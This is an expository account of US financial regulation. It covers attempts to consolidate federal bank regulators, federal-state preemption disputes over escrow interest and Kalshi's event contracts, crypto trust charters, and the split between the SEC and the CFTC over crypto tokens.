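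The promised savings were too small to persuade the doubters. The Comptroller of the Currency estimated them at $150 million to $200 million a year for the government, but the Congressional Budget Office expected them to be "quite small". In *Bank Regulation* (1994), GAO supported fewer agencies but wanted the Federal Reserve's role settled first.

In January 1994 Federal Reserve governor John LaWare proposed two bank supervisors, one of them the Federal Reserve. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, campaigned against a single regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed Chief Opposes a Single Bank Regulator* (1994) reported that he told a convention of independent bankers he shared only the aim of cutting costs. The Treasury gave up on the single regulator in May. An unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen had failed to reach a compromise with Greenspan, while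 the Treasury's Frank Newman said Congress was too busy with health care and other banking bills. Both explanations may be true, since a plan that the Federal Reserve opposed would have needed much more of Congress's time.

### Paulson's Blueprint and Dodd's single regulator

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson published his *Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory Structure* in March 2008, the month Bear Stearns collapsed. Work on it had begun a year earlier, when business groups feared that New York was losing business to London. In the medium term it would have merged the OTS into the OCC and the SEC with the CFTC. In the long term it would have replaced most of the existing structure with five bodies organized by objective:

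- the Federal Reserve, for the stability of markets
- a prudential regulator for banks and insurers
- a regulator of business conduct
- an insurer of customers' accounts
- a regulator of corporate disclosure and governance

Paulson later wrote that he had meant to start a discussion and had not wanted major changes while the system was under strain. Brown doubts that such a detailed plan had so modest an aim. Congress did not take up the long-term plan, whose deregulatory purpose had lost its appeal by then.

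In 1990, Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady suggested moving at least part of the CFTC into the SEC, after the two agencies had quarrelled over the 1987 stock market crash. Members of the agriculture committees in Congress, which have overseen futures since the 1930s, strongly opposed bills that would have given oversight of a merged agency only to the banking and securities committees.

In November 2009 Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, proposed a single bank regulator. American Banker called it a "super-powered OCC" because it would have taken over bank supervision from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The Federal Reserve and many state-chartered banks objected. Dodd scaled the plan back in March 2010, leaving the Federal Reserve to supervise only the largest banking groups. In May the Senate voted 90 to 9 to let the Federal Reserve keep supervising smaller groups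 and state member banks as well.

### How the Office of Thrift Supervision came to an end

Congress created the OTS to replace the old thrift regulator after the insurance fund for thrifts became insolvent in 1986 and again in 1989. The same law merged the fund into the FDIC. Bills to merge the OTS into the OCC appeared from 1995, but the thrift industry and some investment banks that owned thrifts resisted them. They feared losing the advantages of OTS rules and coming under a regulator that their competitors, the commercial banks, already knew well.

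The Dodd-Frank Act transferred the duties of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to other regulators in July 2011, and the agency closed that October. The OCC took over federal thrifts, the FDIC took over state thrifts, and the Federal Reserve took over their parent companies. The failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac, and the rescue of AIG, had persuaded Congress that the OTS was not an effective supervisor.

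The SEC and the Federal Reserve had also performed badly and both survived, so a poor record was not enough by itself to get an agency abolished. The OTS was easier to abolish. Its largest thrift had failed, and Bank of America had absorbed Countrywide, another large source of fees. The agencies with the most influence stood to gain its powers. The banking committees oversaw the OTS and all three of its successors, so no committee lost influence. Congress also kept the federal thrift charter, so the remaining thrifts did not have to become banks.

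The number of federal agencies did not fall, as the Mercatus Center's *Consolidating Bank Supervisors* points out, because the same act created the CFPB.

### Talk of mergers in 2025 and 2026

After the 2024 election, Donald Trump's transition team reportedly considered merging the main bank regulators, possibly by abolishing the FDIC and moving deposit insurance to the Treasury. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration, had also called for consolidation. American Banker's *Politics, history, hubris* quoted the historian Peter Conti-Brown as saying that banks and lawmakers generally support the existing system. Banking Dive later cited reports that the White House was looking for a way to consolidate the regulators without Congress.

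A president can appoint like-minded agency heads and press them to write common rules, but abolishing an agency requires a new law, because statutes create these agencies and assign their duties. In November 2026 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were still issuing some rules separately and others jointly (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). The SEC and the CFTC also chose to cooperate, and in March 2026 they signed a memorandum of understanding that the SEC called "historic" (SEC, 2026).

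### Which political explanations fit

| Plan | Who would have lost powers | Would a committee have lost oversight? | Was there a crisis? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's plan, 1950 | OCC | No | No | The Senate rejected it |
| Hunt Commission, 1971 | Federal Reserve, FDIC | No | No | Later bills omitted it |
| Bush Task Group, 1984 | Federal Reserve, FDIC | No | Rising bank and thrift failures | No law |
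| Clinton plan, 1993–94 | Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, OTS | No | Thrift crisis nearly over | The Treasury withdrew it |
| SEC-CFTC merger in Paulson's Blueprint, 2008 | SEC, CFTC | Yes | Yes | Congress did not take it up |
| Dodd's single regulator, 2009 | Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC, OTS | No | Yes | Dodd abandoned it |
| Abolition of the OTS, 2010 | OTS | No | Yes | Congress enacted it |

Committee jurisdiction helps explain why the CFTC has survived, but it doesn't explain well why the bank agencies stayed separate, since the banking committees would have overseen any merged regulator. In 1993 their chairmen were among the strongest supporters of a merger. Campaign money may strengthen the agriculture committees' attachment to the CFTC, because futures exchanges and traders donate to the members who oversee them. But members would have reason to defend their influence even without the donations,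 so it is hard to tell how much the money matters.

Resistance from agencies fits the bank cases better. Apart from Truman's, every failed plan for bank regulators in the table would have taken powers from the Federal Reserve, while the one that succeeded in 2010 gave it more. But a private commission's 1961 plan to put the Federal Reserve in charge of all federal bank supervision failed too. The cases are too few to prove that the Federal Reserve's opposition was decisive, particularly since it usually had allies. State officials and state-chartered banks wanted a federal supervisor that depended on state charters for its role. Many firms also preferred a regulator they knew, and some valued being able to switch to another. Tom Hoenig, a former vice chairman of the FDIC, has argued that keeping three bank regulators suits the regulators, Congress and the industry, according to FinRegRag's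 *Why We Have the Bank Regulators We Have*.

Between crises, the agencies stayed separate because merging them did not seem urgent. As late as August 2005, the Congressional Research Service (2005) wrote that most policymakers and knowledgeable observers considered the structure sound. A crisis makes reform more urgent, but officials who are busy rescuing banks are reluctant to reorganize the banks' supervisors at the same time. Both completed mergers followed a crisis, but so did Dodd's failed attempt. A crisis therefore seems to make a merger possible only when the agency that would disappear has few defenders left.

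### The case for several regulators and the case for one

Not all opposition to mergers was self-interested. Specialized agencies can build knowledge of a particular business, and experienced staff may leave during a reorganization. Brown, who favours consolidation, accepts that a very large agency could be unwieldy and slow to respond to small firms.

A second regulator can also catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose an examiner misses 30 percent of unsafe banks and wrongly faults 10 percent of sound ones. If two examiners judge every bank independently and either can act alone, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the unsafe banks. But the share of sound banks wrongly faulted by at least one examiner rises from 10 percent to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent. The benefit shrinks if both examiners rely on the same ratings and models, as most agencies did before 2008. It disappears if the second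 agency cannot get access to the bank, which was the FDIC's difficulty at Washington Mutual.

Scholars and officials disagree about whether a merger would increase the risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. In the 1970s the Justice Department opposed a single bank regulator because an agency responsible for everything tends to protect its firms from competition. The economist Milton Friedman attacked the 1961 plan for the Federal Reserve because he thought it would expand arbitrary power without an effective check. Brown argues that capture is less likely when an agency regulates industries with competing interests, which push it in different directions. Her argument supports a single regulator for banks, insurers and securities firms more than one for banks alone.

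Competition between regulators is just as disputed. LaWare wanted to preserve a "healthy process of dynamic tension" in rule-making, in which a bank could escape an unreasonable supervisor by changing its charter. Shull, in *Reorganizing the Federal Bank Regulatory Agencies*, argues that agencies compete to attract the firms they regulate, which holds regulation back, and concludes that only a unified agency can do the whole job.

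Which of them is right depends largely on who bears the losses from a lenient rule. A bank does little harm by choosing the agency that requires less paperwork. But when a rule limits risk, the bank gains from a looser one while the deposit insurance fund and other firms may bear the losses, which the bank has no reason to consider when it chooses a regulator. Congress can reduce this problem without merging the agencies. Existing rules already limit switching by a poorly performing bank while its supervisor is taking corrective action, and equal examination fees would remove another reason to switch.

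The Federal Reserve's role is harder to settle. James Robertson, a former vice chairman, wanted to take supervision away from it because a central bank might judge loans "through rose-colored glasses today and black ones tomorrow" to suit its monetary policy. Volcker thought that reports from another agency could not replace direct supervision. Shull favours a unified agency but also wants the Federal Reserve involved in regulatory policy. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend to Bear Stearns and AIG without having supervised either, which supports Volcker's concern about information. But the Clinton plan could have met much of that concern by giving the Federal Reserve a place in examinations without making it the supervisor.

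## State regulators beside the federal agencies, 2004 to 2026

Even a complete merger of the federal agencies would have left fifty state systems in place. Federal law can override state law, a power known as preemption. Federal and state authorities have fought repeatedly since 2004 over how far that power reaches.

### The powers of the states

Most American banks have a state charter, and the states also regulate insurance. The Supreme Court opened the insurance industry to federal regulation in 1944, but Congress returned it to state control a year later in the McCarran-Ferguson Act. State insurance departments set capital requirements, examine insurers and review policies. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders up to a limit.

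State securities laws, often called blue sky laws, are older than the SEC. In 1996 Congress stopped the states from reviewing offerings of exchange-listed shares and mutual funds, but states can still pursue fraud. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can also sue financial firms under the state's consumer laws. Since 2010 attorneys general have been able to enforce parts of federal consumer finance law.

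### What a payments or crypto firm needs

A company that moves customers' money without a bank charter needs a money-transmitter licence in nearly every state where it has customers. Montana has long been the exception, so a nationwide firm needs about 50 licences, including one for the District of Columbia. Operating without a required state licence is also a federal crime.

In 2021 the association of state bank supervisors published a model law to align the terms, and more than half the states have adopted at least part of it. It requires a firm to have a net worth of at least 3 percent of its first $100 million in assets, 2 percent of the next $900 million and 0.5 percent of the rest. A firm with $500 million in assets would need $3 million plus $8 million, or $11 million. Firms must also post a bond, generally capped at $500,000 in each state, and hold safe assets, such as cash and Treasury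 securities, worth at least as much as they owe their customers. The rule on safe assets provides most of the protection for customers, because $11 million would cover only a small loss on $500 million in assets.

| Activity | Usual permission | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Sending money for customers | Registration with the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, and about 50 state licences | Deposit insurance or loans from the Federal Reserve |
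| Storing or exchanging crypto assets | Money-transmitter licences in many states, and a special licence in New York and a few others | A ruling on whether a token is a security |
| Making consumer loans | Separate lending licences in many states | One interest limit for the whole country |
| Selling tokens that are securities | Registration with the SEC, or an exemption, and sometimes a state filing | Any assurance that the investment is sound |

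State money-transmission laws generally exempt banks, so a bank charter can replace dozens of licences, even for a firm that does not want to take deposits.

### Which state laws bind a national bank

A state can regulate a national bank only if federal law does not preempt the state's law and the state has a lawful way to enforce it.

In January 2004 the OCC issued two rules. The first displaced most state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's lending, deposit-taking or other powers, including predatory-lending laws. The loss of those predatory-lending laws contributed to the housing boom in some counties. The second rule stopped states from enforcing even the laws that still applied to those banks.

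Michigan wanted to license and inspect a mortgage company owned by Wachovia, a national bank. In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the OCC's supervision of the bank extended to its subsidiary and that the state could not license or inspect it.

New York did better two years later. Its attorney general had asked several national banks for data on their mortgage lending to check for racial discrimination. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Court held, 5–4, that a state may not inspect a national bank as a supervisor would, or demand its records on the state's own authority. But a state attorney general may sue the bank to enforce a state law that federal law has not displaced.

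Congress then narrowed preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act. A state consumer finance law is now preempted only if it discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or is displaced by another federal law. The OCC must decide case by case and support its decision with substantial evidence. Congress also reversed the result in *Watters*, so a national bank's subsidiary must follow state law like any other company.

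The meaning of "significantly interferes" is still disputed, mainly because of mortgage escrow accounts. A lender collects money in these accounts to pay the borrower's property tax and insurance. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2 percent interest, so a borrower with an average escrow balance of $5,000 would earn at least $100 a year. Bank of America paid no interest and argued that federal law preempted the requirement.

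In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a test that would have barred any state control over a national bank's powers. It told judges to compare each state law with those in its earlier cases. For example, the Court had let Kentucky take over abandoned bank deposits in 1944, but in 1954 it struck down a New York law that banned national banks from using the word "savings" in advertisements. The Court did not say which of these an escrow law resembles more.

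Lower courts have disagreed since. According to Mondaq's *Interest On Escrow*, the First Circuit upheld Rhode Island's law in September 2025 because the bank had not shown that its practical effects were serious enough. The Ninth Circuit left California's law in force a month later, but only because an older decision bound it. In the Second Circuit's *Cantero v. Bank of America N.A* (2026), the majority again ruled for the bank, reasoning that New York's law targets banks and limits their power to set the terms of escrow accounts. Judge Myrna Pérez, dissenting, thought this brought back the test that the Supreme Court had rejected. She has a point, since nearly any consumer law takes some choice away from a bank. If losing that choice is enough, nearly any such law would count as "significantly" interfering with the bank's powers.

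Ten days after the Second Circuit's decision, the OCC declared the escrow laws of fourteen states and territories preempted. *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that critics accused the OCC of reviving the approach Congress had curtailed after the crisis. In August a coalition of ten states asked a federal court to block the OCC's rules (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). On 5 October the Supreme Court invited the federal government's views on all three escrow cases, a sign of interest but not a decision to hear them, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Takes Next Step Toward Resolving National Bank Act Preemption Split*.

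### New York's BitLicense and Wyoming's charters

Preemption did not prevent states from regulating where there was no federal regime. In June 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services began requiring a "BitLicense" from companies that store, transmit or exchange crypto assets for New Yorkers. A licensee must hold in full the assets it owes customers, keep the capital the department requires and run a cybersecurity programme. It also needs approval before it offers a materially new product. Several exchanges, including Kraken, left the state within weeks rather than apply.

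The licence gave New York examiners access to firms that no federal agency supervised for safety, but it did not guarantee good controls. In January 2023 Coinbase, a licensee since 2017, agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance after the department found more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions. A regulated firm could also connect its customers to a business outside the licence. Gemini, which New York regulated, passed customers' assets to an unregulated lender that froze withdrawals in November 2022. The customers eventually recovered their assets.

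Wyoming tried to attract crypto firms by creating a charter in 2019 for "special purpose depository institutions", which must hold liquid assets worth at least 100 percent of their deposits and may not lend customers' dollars. These banks avoid most of the risk of having to sell assets quickly to repay depositors, which makes ordinary banks prone to runs. But to make payments directly, they need an account at the Federal Reserve, which a state cannot grant. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused an account to Custodia, a Wyoming bank, in January 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the Reserve Bank's right to refuse in October 2025.

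### The OCC's fintech and trust charters

In July 2018 the OCC also offered a national charter to technology firms that lend or make payments without taking deposits. New York had sued over the idea in 2017, but the court found the suit premature. The state sued again in September 2018, arguing that lenders with this charter could ignore its interest rate caps and that its financial regulator would lose fees. In 2019 a district judge ruled for New York, holding that "the business of banking" requires taking deposits. The Second Circuit threw the case out in 2021 because no such company had applied and New York had suffered no harm. It did not decide whether the OCC had the power to grant the charter, and no company ever received one.

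Crypto firms took another route, the national trust charter. A trust company traditionally acts as a fiduciary, managing property for someone else's benefit, whereas many crypto firms mostly provide custody, holding customers' tokens and following their instructions. On 12 December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved five crypto-focused trust banks, none of which will take deposits or carry deposit insurance. Cadwalader's *OCC Conditionally Approves Five Crypto-Focused National Trust Bank Charters* (2025) notes that three of them, BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos, were state trust companies converting to federal supervision.

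In March 2026 the OCC changed its chartering rule. A national bank previously had to conduct fiduciary activities or perform one of three core functions: taking deposits, paying checks or lending. Legal 500's *Community Banks File Suit Against OCC Over Bank Charters To Crypto Entities* (2026) explains that the new rule replaces "fiduciary activities" with the operations of a trust company and related activities.

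The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which represents small banks, sued on 2 October. According to its complaint, the OCC has approved 21 trust charters under the Trump administration, at least 13 of them for crypto companies. The National Law Review's *ICBA Sues OCC Over Crypto National Trust Bank Charters* describes the dispute, which is about the meaning of a sentence that Congress added in 1978. The sentence allows the OCC to limit a national bank to the operations of a trust company "and activities related thereto". The ICBA argues that this lets the OCC restrict a bank that has fiduciary powers, but not charter a firm that neither takes deposits nor acts as a fiduciary. The OCC replies that Congress used the word "fiduciary" elsewhere in the statute, so "trust company" must mean something different.

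The banks also have a commercial motive, and Goodwin's *Industry Stakeholders Raise Concerns Over Fintech Trust Charter Applications* (2025) reports suspicions that they want to keep competitors out. Their complaint about unequal rules still has merit, since trust banks do not have to meet some requirements that apply to insured banks. A victory in the suit might not undo much, because the suit does not suspend charters already granted, and JPMorgan's analysts consider such charters "hard to reverse in practice", according to the Crypto Valley Journal.

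### Sports bets or swaps

The largest current conflict between state and federal regulators concerns Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC approved in 2020. Kalshi sells event contracts. One might cost 60 cents and pay $1 if a certain team wins, so the buyer gains 40 cents or loses 60. A bet with a sportsbook can give the same result. The main difference is that a sportsbook takes the other side of the bet, while on Kalshi another trader usually does.

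Vladeck writes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that federal law lets an exchange "self-certify" a new contract and list it without advance approval. Kalshi did this with sports contracts in January 2025, and the CFTC did not intervene. Sports made up more than 90 percent of Kalshi's trades that year.

The first dispute was over election contracts. In 2023 the CFTC barred Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress. It lost in court a year later and dropped its appeal in May 2025. The agency now defends prediction markets and claims exclusive authority over them.

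The states say Kalshi is running unlicensed gambling. Whether they are right depends largely on the definition of a swap that Congress adopted in 2010, which covers contracts on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A football game has such consequences for hotels and broadcasters. According to the gambling news site InGame, the Third Circuit accepted a broad reading because a narrower one would go beyond the text. The states object that this reading would also make ordinary casino bets swaps, which would be illegal unless they moved to a federal exchange. Congress seems unlikely to have outlawed Nevada's sportsbooks without mentioning them.

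Four federal appeals courts ruled in 2026 on whether states can enforce their gambling laws against Kalshi, a prediction market. One ruled for Kalshi, in an opinion written by Porter (2026), *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty*. The other three ruled against it, according to Meggesto's (2026) *Ninth Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts*, ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* and CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws*.

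| Appeals court | State | Date | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | New Jersey | 6 April | For Kalshi | Federal law probably preempts the state's |
| Ninth Circuit | Nevada | 28 August | For the state | Sports contracts are probably not swaps; election contracts went back to the lower court |
| Sixth Circuit | Ohio, Tennessee | 25 September | For the states | Kalshi had not shown that the contracts are swaps, and federal law does not displace state gambling law |
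| Fourth Circuit | Maryland | 17 November | For the state, 2–1 | One judge said the contracts are not swaps; another said the state keeps its authority even if they are |

All four rulings concern temporary orders while the lawsuits continue. On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to review its case, and 39 states and the District of Columbia have backed the request (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). On 1 December, the full Sixth Circuit declined to reconsider its panel's decision (Perera, 2026, *6th Circ. Leaves Ohio, Tenn. Win Against Kalshi Intact*).

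Some state courts have ordered Kalshi to stop, while the CFTC has told exchanges to keep operating nationwide. The CFTC has sued 12 states, and Utah has brought 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders, according to UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi*. A ban in New York could close the whole company because its headquarters are there, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi faces New York restraining order bid after remand*. Setty (2026) reported in *Judge Bars Kalshi Sports Trades For New Yorkers Under 21* that Kalshi has agreed for now to keep New Yorkers under 21 out of its sports contracts.

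Preemption could leave customers with fewer protections unless the CFTC adds its own. Maryland's licensing law bars sportsbooks from marketing to people at risk of gambling harm, and the state's attorney general says federal commodities rules were never meant to provide that kind of protection. Kalshi's best argument is that a national exchange cannot easily run one market under fifty sets of rules.

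### Early movers, backstops and competition in laxity

States have often acted before the federal government. They restricted predatory mortgages years before the Federal Reserve did so broadly, and New York licensed crypto firms ten years before Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a stablecoin law. That law lets smaller issuers choose state supervision.

States can also step in when a federal agency withdraws. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Capital One, a national bank, alleging that it had cost savers more than $2 billion by leaving them in an old account with a low interest rate. The agency dropped the case in February, and New York's attorney general sued over the same accounts in May. *Cuomo* permits such suits, but it does not let the attorney general examine the bank, and she sues mainly for her own state's residents. Politics affects which states act. The National Law Review's *Cantero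 II* calls the ten states that challenged the OCC "blue", though the coalition against Kalshi is bipartisan.

Holding fifty state licences costs money, and the burden is heaviest for small firms because much of the paperwork is the same whatever a firm's size. States have reduced the burden by sharing examinations. State supervision is also uneven. The study of alternating bank examinations found state examiners more lenient than federal ones. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a California charter. California's regulator later admitted that it had been too slow to make the bank fix known problems, but the Federal Reserve, which also supervised the bank, was slow too.

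A state can attract financial firms with lenient rules more easily when those rules also cover the firms' business in other states. Money-transmitter licensing limits this, because a firm must meet the rules of each state where it has customers. A bank charter can let a firm apply its home state's rules elsewhere. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge borrowers in any state the interest rate allowed in the bank's home state. South Dakota then abolished its cap, and Citibank moved its credit card business there in 1981. The OCC's trust charter gives crypto firms a similar way to avoid state licensing, so the lenient regulator could now be a federal agency. Whether it is depends largely on how strictly the OCC supervises the firms it has accepted.

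## Crypto assets between two agencies, and the collapse of FTX, 2013 to 2022

A crypto asset, or token, is a digital item whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept on many computers. Bitcoin, the oldest, dates from 2009. For years, an American exchange for buying and selling tokens needed little more than state money-transmitter licences and registration with the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, neither of which was designed for trading venues. The SEC and the CFTC each claimed part of the business, but no federal agency supervised token exchanges the way the SEC supervises stock exchanges. In November 2022 FTX, one of the world's largest token exchanges, went bankrupt after passing billions of dollars of customers' money to a trading firm with the same main owner.

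### Why a token can fit two definitions

In 2014 Coinflip, a small San Francisco company, ran a website where about 400 users could trade options on bitcoin. The CFTC charged it with running an unregistered trading venue. The settlement, CFTC's *In the Matter of Coinflip, Inc., d/b/a Derivabit, and Francisco Riordan* (2015), relied on the open-ended definition of a commodity, which covers any right or interest in which people trade futures now or may later. The agency concluded that bitcoin and other virtual currencies fit this definition. To show that the definition was broad, it cited the Seventh Circuit's 1982 ruling on Ginnie Mae options, which the Supreme Court had since vacated.

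The CFTC (2015) announced its settlement with Coinflip as its first finding that virtual currencies are commodities. Coinflip agreed to stop the conduct at issue and paid no fine. Because it settled without admitting anything, no court reviewed the agency's reasoning at the time.

Whether a token is a security depends mainly on what its buyers have been promised. If a company sells a token to raise money for a project, the sale may create an investment contract, which is a security. If an exchange then lists a future on that token, the token is also a commodity. The SEC supervises ordinary buying and selling of the token if it is a security, even if it is also a commodity.

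### The Howey test

The test for an investment contract comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey Company planted about 500 acres of citrus trees a year in Florida and sold half of that land in narrow strips to finance more planting. A sister company offered to tend the trees under a contract that usually ran for ten years, and buyers of 85 percent of the acreage accepted. Most buyers lived outside Florida, and many were guests at Howey's hotel. Those who accepted the contract had no right to particular fruit, and the sister company pooled the harvest and paid each of them a share of the profits.

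Howey said it was selling land, but the Court looked at the economic substance and found that the strips of land were a convenient way to divide shares in a citrus business. Justice Frankfurter dissented because two lower courts had treated the land sale and the service contract as separate agreements, and nine of the 51 buyers had taken only the land. The majority answered that offering the land and the service contract together was enough.

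Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) lists the four parts of the test as courts now apply it:

- an investment of money
- in a common enterprise
- with a reasonable expectation of profits
- to be derived from the efforts of others

The Court wrote that profits must come "solely" from the efforts of others. Peirce (2019) pointed out in *How We Howey*, a speech she gave as an SEC commissioner, that courts and the SEC no longer insist on that word. If they did, a promoter could escape the law by giving investors some trivial task.

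### Three sales under the test

| Part of the test | Bitcoin | Token sold to fund a project | The same token resold later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the previous owner receives it |
| Common enterprise | Hard to find, since nobody pools the buyers' money | Yes, the company spends the pooled money on the project | Disputed |
| Expectation of profits | Often | Usually | Often |
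| Efforts of others | No company's work determines the price | Yes, the company must build what it promised | Depends on what the company still has to do and whom it promised |
| Result | Not a security | Security | No settled answer by 2022 |

Buying bitcoin in the hope that its price will rise is much like buying gold. No company issues bitcoin, and its anonymous inventor stopped taking part years ago. But an investment sold for bitcoin can still be a security. In 2013 the SEC sued Trendon Shavers, who had promised investors 7 percent a week on bitcoin they sent him, and a Texas court held that paying in bitcoin counted as investing money.

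Suppose 10,000 people each pay a company $100 for tokens that will buy storage on a computer network, which the company will use the $1 million to build. If the network succeeds, each buyer's tokens may be worth $300, and if it fails, they will be worth nothing. This sale meets all four parts of the test. The token's future use as a means of payment doesn't change this, because the buyers in Howey also received something useful, land with orange trees.

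Resale is a harder case. A year later, one of the 10,000 sells her tokens on an exchange to a stranger for $150. His money goes to her, not to the company, which may never have promised him anything. Many industry lawyers compare him to someone who buys a strip of orange grove from one of Howey's customers without the service contract, and so owns only the grove. The SEC replied that he still depends on the company to finish the network and reads the same publicity as the first buyers did.

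The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion from 175 initial purchasers, who were to receive tokens when its network started. It claimed an exemption for private sales, but most purchasers were free to resell almost at once. In March 2020 a federal court stopped Telegram from delivering the tokens, according to Orrick's *The SEC Sends a Telegram to European Token Offerings*. The judge treated the first sale and the resales as a single scheme, with the initial purchasers as a channel to the public. This reasoning covers resales planned from the start, but not a sale between two strangers years later.

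### From the DAO report to the Ripple suit

The SEC first applied the Howey test to a token in July 2017, in a report on The DAO, an investment fund run largely by computer code. The fund had sold tokens for what was then about $150 million in ether, the second-largest crypto asset. Holders could vote on the fund's investments, but the SEC concluded that the tokens were still securities because the holders were scattered and anonymous and relied on the founders to choose which proposals went to a vote. The SEC brought no charges, so the report served as a warning.

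Companies were then raising billions of dollars by selling new tokens to the public in initial coin offerings (ICOs). In early 2018, SEC chairman Jay Clayton told the Senate, as quoted by Peirce, "I believe every ICO I've seen is a security."

Ether did not fit easily with this view, because its developers had also raised money by selling it to the public, in 2014. In a June 2018 speech, William Hinman, who headed the SEC division that reviews securities offerings, asked whether a token first sold as a security could "ever be later sold" as something else, according to IAS Plus' *Digital Asset Transactions* (2018). Hinman thought it could if the network had become "sufficiently decentralized", as Dechert's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Director Discusses Digital Assets* reports. Buyers would then no longer depend on any identifiable group's work. He put ether in this category, leaving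 aside how it had first been sold. Its price then jumped by about 10 percent, according to *SEC Director Hinman's Ether Comments* (2018), a post on the blog Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation.

Hinman did not say how a company could measure decentralization, and his speech did not bind the SEC, as the National Law Review noted. He had presented the speech as his own view, but when an opponent in court demanded the drafts, the SEC argued in its *Motion for Reconsideration of Ruling on DPP* (2022) that it conveyed the approach of his whole division. Staff across the agency had worked on 68 drafts. Companies had good reason to treat the speech as policy, though they could not rely on it in court.

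In April 2019 SEC staff published the *Framework for "Investment Contract" Analysis of Digital Assets*. The staff had found that a common enterprise "typically exists" with digital assets, so the main issue was usually whether buyers relied on the efforts of others. They asked whether an "Active Participant", such as a promoter, did managerial work essential to the project's success, and listed dozens of facts that could point either way. The list helped lawyers write an opinion, but they could not be sure the opinion was right. The framework stayed in place until March 2026, according to Cahill's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2026).

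The CFTC's chairman said in October 2019 that ether was a commodity. The CFTC and the SEC were therefore treating ether similarly, but they had not agreed on how to treat other tokens.

In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple Labs and two of its executives, alleging that they had raised more than $1.3 billion since 2013 by selling the token XRP without registering it. Ripple replied that it had never had fair notice that the SEC considered XRP a security. In 2015 the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau had fined the company for selling XRP without registering as a money services business, and had called the token a virtual currency. Within weeks of the SEC's lawsuit, Coinbase and other American exchanges stopped trading XRP, although the SEC had not sued them. The judge did not rule on whether Ripple had sold securities until 2023.

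Gary Gensler, who became SEC chair in 2021, told a conference that August, "Right now, we just don't have enough investor protection in crypto" (Gensler, 2021). Under him the SEC claimed that most tokens other than bitcoin were securities, as Baker Donelson's *A Potential Turning Point in Crypto Regulation* (2026) recounts. In July 2022 the agency named nine tokens as securities in an insider-trading case against a former Coinbase employee, but did not sue the companies that issued them. CFTC commissioner Caroline Pham publicly criticized this as regulation by enforcement.

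### What neither agency could do

The CFTC has exclusive authority over futures, options and swaps on commodities, with few exceptions, as Skadden's *CFTC Asserts Jurisdiction in Bitcoin Markets* (2015) explains. It has much narrower powers in the spot market, where people buy assets for immediate delivery. Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act bans deception and manipulation in connection with "a contract of sale of any commodity in interstate commerce". This ban covers spot sales, but the act does not require spot exchanges to register, nor does it let the CFTC write general rules for them.

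In *CFTC v. McDonnell* (2018), Judge Jack Weinstein of the federal court in Brooklyn held that virtual currencies are commodities and that the CFTC could sue over fraud in spot sales, even when no futures were involved. Other agencies kept their own powers. Patrick McDonnell had taken money and virtual currency from customers for trading advice, then shut his website and kept what they had sent. The court later ordered him to pay more than $1.1 million. The CFTC's power was useful but limited, since the agency could act only after McDonnell had taken the money.

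| Power over a token exchange | CFTC, if the token is not a security | SEC, if the token is a security |
|---|---|---|
| Punish fraud and manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Require the exchange to register | No | Yes |
| Examine its books regularly | No | Yes |
| Set rules on custody, conflicts of interest and capital | No | Yes |

Purchases with borrowed money are an exception. Suppose a customer buys $10,000 of bitcoin with $2,000 of her own and $8,000 borrowed from the exchange. Unless she actually receives the bitcoin within 28 days, the law treats the purchase like a futures contract, and it must take place on a CFTC-regulated exchange. If she pays the full $10,000 herself, the CFTC can act only against fraud or manipulation.

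In October 2022 FSOC's *Report on Digital Asset Financial Stability Risks and Regulation* (2022) described this gap and asked Congress to let federal regulators write rules for spot markets in tokens that are not securities. The agencies had mostly left alone the spot markets for physical goods such as grain and metals because dealers and other large firms dominate them, but the public was speculating directly in bitcoin. Token exchanges, unlike wheat merchants, also held their customers' assets. The lawyers Daly, Elovitz and colleagues (2015) had already warned clients, in *CFTC Determines That Bitcoin and Other Virtual Currencies Are Commodities*, that the lack of control over the "physical" bitcoin market might hold back derivatives based on it.

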